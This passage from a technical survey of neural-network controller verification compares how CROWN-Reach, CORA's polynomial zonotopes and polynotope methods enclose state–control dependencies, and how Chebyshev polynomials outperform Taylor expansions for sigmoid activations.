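CROWN-Reach also combines CROWN with Taylor models, but published accounts conflict on how it connects them. Shen and Chou write that earlier tools of this kind, including CROWN-Reach and POLAR, typically exchange only intervals. In the competition report by Sasaki and colleagues, however, the developers of CROWN-Reach write that it computes linear bounds on the network with CROWN or α-CROWN, computes the plant's Taylor models with the Flow\* library, and combines the two symbolically. The tool refines the result by splitting the initial set and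 has a separate component that searches for violations by sampling.

Both accounts could describe the same program, because the set passes between the plant and the network twice. The tool may first enclose the state's Taylor model in an axis-aligned box, since CROWN takes a box as input. CROWN then returns bounds such as −0.5x ± 0.01, in which x is still a variable. The tool can substitute the state's full Taylor model for x, so the control input contains the state's symbols even though CROWN computed the bounds over a box.

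Such an interface would lose much less precision than a full exchange of intervals. In the example x′ = u it would lose none, because an affine network has the same bounds over any set. For the octagon, the upright box widens the range of x₁ − x₂ from [−1.3, 2.3] to [−2.1, 3.1], which raises the error of the ReLU neuron from ±0.42 to ±0.63. This loosens the network enclosure, but the enclosure of the next state still accounts for the controller's corrections. DiffReach's extra input layer would remove the remaining loss.

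This reading is an inference that I could not check against a description of the algorithm, because the developers were still preparing that paper in 2026. It is more plausible than an interface that passes intervals in both directions, because the developers explicitly describe the symbolic combination and because Shen and Chou's remark is weak evidence about CROWN-Reach. Their remark is wrong about POLAR, which carries a Taylor model through every neuron. However, Shen and Chou thank the CROWN-Reach team for discussions and may know details of the code that the competition report omits.

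CROWN-Reach's results don't clearly fit either account. It proves the quadrotor requirement, which JuliaReach fails to prove, but only with 1,024 boxes. With that much splitting, even an interface that loses dependencies might succeed.

### Sets that can bend

Symbolic zonotopes and linear Taylor models retain the link between state and control, but they approximate every curve linearly. Polynomial zonotopes, which CORA uses, can retain the link and represent curves. Xie and Alanwar define a polynomial zonotope as a centre plus two groups of generators. In the dependent group, each generator's coefficient is a product of powers of symbols, such as a² or ab. In the independent group, each generator's coefficient is a symbol that occurs nowhere else, as in an ordinary zonotope.

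The Taylor model with 0.6a² and 0.6b² that Algorithm 1 had to enclose in an octagon is already a polynomial zonotope. Its centre is (1.7, 1.2), and its generators (−0.5, 0.3), (0.4, 0.8), (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) multiply a, b, a² and b². It needs no enclosure, so it keeps its true area of about 2.4 instead of growing to 4.84. A Taylor model with a remainder can also be written as a polynomial zonotope, because each side of the remainder box becomes an independent generator. Polynomial zonotopes are more flexible than the Taylor models of Algorithm 1, since their independent generators can be slanted and their number of symbols can vary.

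The network's weights map a polynomial zonotope to another one exactly. The activation functions can now be enclosed more tightly, because a parabola can take the place of DeepZ's line. Trapiello and colleagues give the formulas for symbolic polynotopes, which are polynomial expressions with labelled symbols. For an input between −1.3 and 2.3, their enclosure of ReLU is

0.217x² + 0.5x + 0.144 ± 0.144.

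The error is about a third of the ±0.415 in DeepZ's strip and is also smaller than the ±0.184 of POLAR's order-4 Bernstein polynomial on the same range. The formulas apply when neither end of the input range is more than twice as far from zero as the other, which is where a straight strip does worst. In all such cases the error is at most three eighths of the strip's. Trapiello and colleagues tested polynotopes on networks in isolation and report no closed-loop results. Their analysis of a network with four layers of 100 neurons each took 3.3 seconds.

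#### When the polynomials have to shrink

Curved expressions grow quickly. Suppose a state has four symbols, a controller has 64 neurons per layer, and a parabola encloses each activation. After the first layer, each neuron's output has up to 15 terms in the four original symbols, plus a term for its own error symbol. The next layer's weights mix all 64 outputs, so each of its inputs has up to 79 terms. Squaring one of these inputs for the next parabola gives up to 3,110 terms, and another layer would square the result.

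A tool must therefore reduce the polynomial zonotope during the analysis. Xie and Alanwar's implementation limits the total degree of the dependent part and the number of independent generators, and encloses everything that exceeds them. A term that moves into the independent part loses its relation to the original symbols, so reduction gives up some of the curvature and some of the link to the state.

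To see the effect on control, suppose x = a + 0.1β, where β belongs to an independent generator, and u = −0.5x. If the analysis adds x and u as if their β terms were independent, the term in a shrinks to 0.5a, but the independent part grows from 0.1 to 0.15. As more of the set moves into the independent part, the polynomial zonotope behaves more like the unlinked sets of Algorithm 1.

Range bounds are another source of error. A tool needs a neuron's input range before it can enclose the activation. One sum gives the exact range of a zonotope, but a Taylor model requires bounding a polynomial, which is as difficult here as in the conversion to a zonotope.

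CORA's competition results show both the strengths and weaknesses of this representation. CORA's main success is the quadrotor, which it verifies without the heavy splitting that CROWN-Reach needs. It can also automatically refine the enclosures of individual neurons when the first result is too loose, so the user has less tuning to do.

On the docking benchmark, by contrast, CORA's enclosure explodes. The spacecraft's equations of motion are linear and should need hardly any approximation, so the growth most likely comes from enclosing and reducing the output of the controller, which has 512 tanh neurons. A common representation removes the need to convert between plant and network, but the accumulated errors can still grow faster than the controller corrects them.

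### Replacing the Taylor expansion

A polynomial zonotope can represent only images under polynomial maps. Xie and Alanwar prove that no polynomial zonotope of any degree equals the graph of a sigmoid over an interval, so every tool has to approximate such functions. Most tools use a Taylor expansion, which loses accuracy away from the centre of the range. This works for a narrow set, but a wide set needs a polynomial that stays accurate across the whole range.

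Chebyshev interpolation approximates a function with a polynomial that agrees with it at points spread over the whole range and placed more densely near the ends. This shortened version of Xie and Alanwar's table lists the largest error for the sigmoid function with inputs between −4 and 4.

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
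| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The sigmoid's values lie between 0 and 1, so the Taylor polynomials are useless here, and raising their degree makes them worse. Even DeepZ, which bounds the sigmoid between two parallel lines, does better, with an error of ±0.41. Bernstein polynomials, which POLAR uses, do converge, but slowly.

As with tanh, the cause is the nearest pole in the complex plane, which for the sigmoid lies at a distance d of about 3.14 from zero. Xie and Alanwar turn this into a limit on the sets that a tool can handle. If the tool requires an error of at most ε, a Taylor polynomial of high degree N works only for half-widths up to about

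d · ε^(1/N).

This never exceeds d, whatever the degree. Chebyshev polynomials work for any width if the degree is high enough, and for wide ranges the required degree grows roughly in proportion to the width. At degree 16 and an error of one millionth, the largest half-width that Xie and Alanwar could certify for the sigmoid was 1.42 with Taylor polynomials and 1.9 times that with Chebyshev polynomials.

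The limit is tightest where a controller switches between two behaviours. For small τ, the sigmoid σ(x/τ) approximates such a switch, and its nearest poles are only πτ from the switching point. A set that straddles the switch must therefore be very narrow for a Taylor expansion to work.

This improvement changes only the polynomial and its error bound, and computing the Chebyshev coefficients takes about as much work as computing the Taylor coefficients. Because the rest of the analysis can stay as it is, Xie and Alanwar were able to compare the two versions using the same sets, reduction steps and step sizes. Any difference in the results must then come from the choice of polynomial.

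Chebyshev polynomials do not help when the equations are already polynomial, because neither version then approximates anything. In 280 paired runs on two standard oscillators, the enclosures were identical. For sines, cosines and exponentials, which have no poles, the certifiable width at most doubles. The unicycle's plant contains no nonlinear functions other than these and products, so it would gain little. The theorem does not apply to a ReLU, which has a kink on the real line. Chebyshev polynomials mainly help controllers with sigmoid or tanh activations, and plants with fractions, provided that the sets are wide. The modest gains on the cruise control and the larger ones on TORA, reported in the previous section, fit this pattern.

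The method does not address the other losses. It adds each approximation's error bound as a box, so these errors have no labelled symbols, and reduction still limits the number of terms. Xie and Alanwar attribute the ceiling they observe at high degrees to this box, not to the systems they analysed.

Their proofs also apply only to discrete-time maps. The closed-loop tests advance the plant by one fixed step of a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, a standard formula for simulating differential equations, and the proof covers only that simulation. The error per step shrinks with the fifth power of the step size, so it is far smaller than an Euler step's. Existing validated integrators can bound this error, and adding the bound to the set at each step would extend the proof to the real plant at the sampling times. Covering the motion between those times would require a further enclosure.
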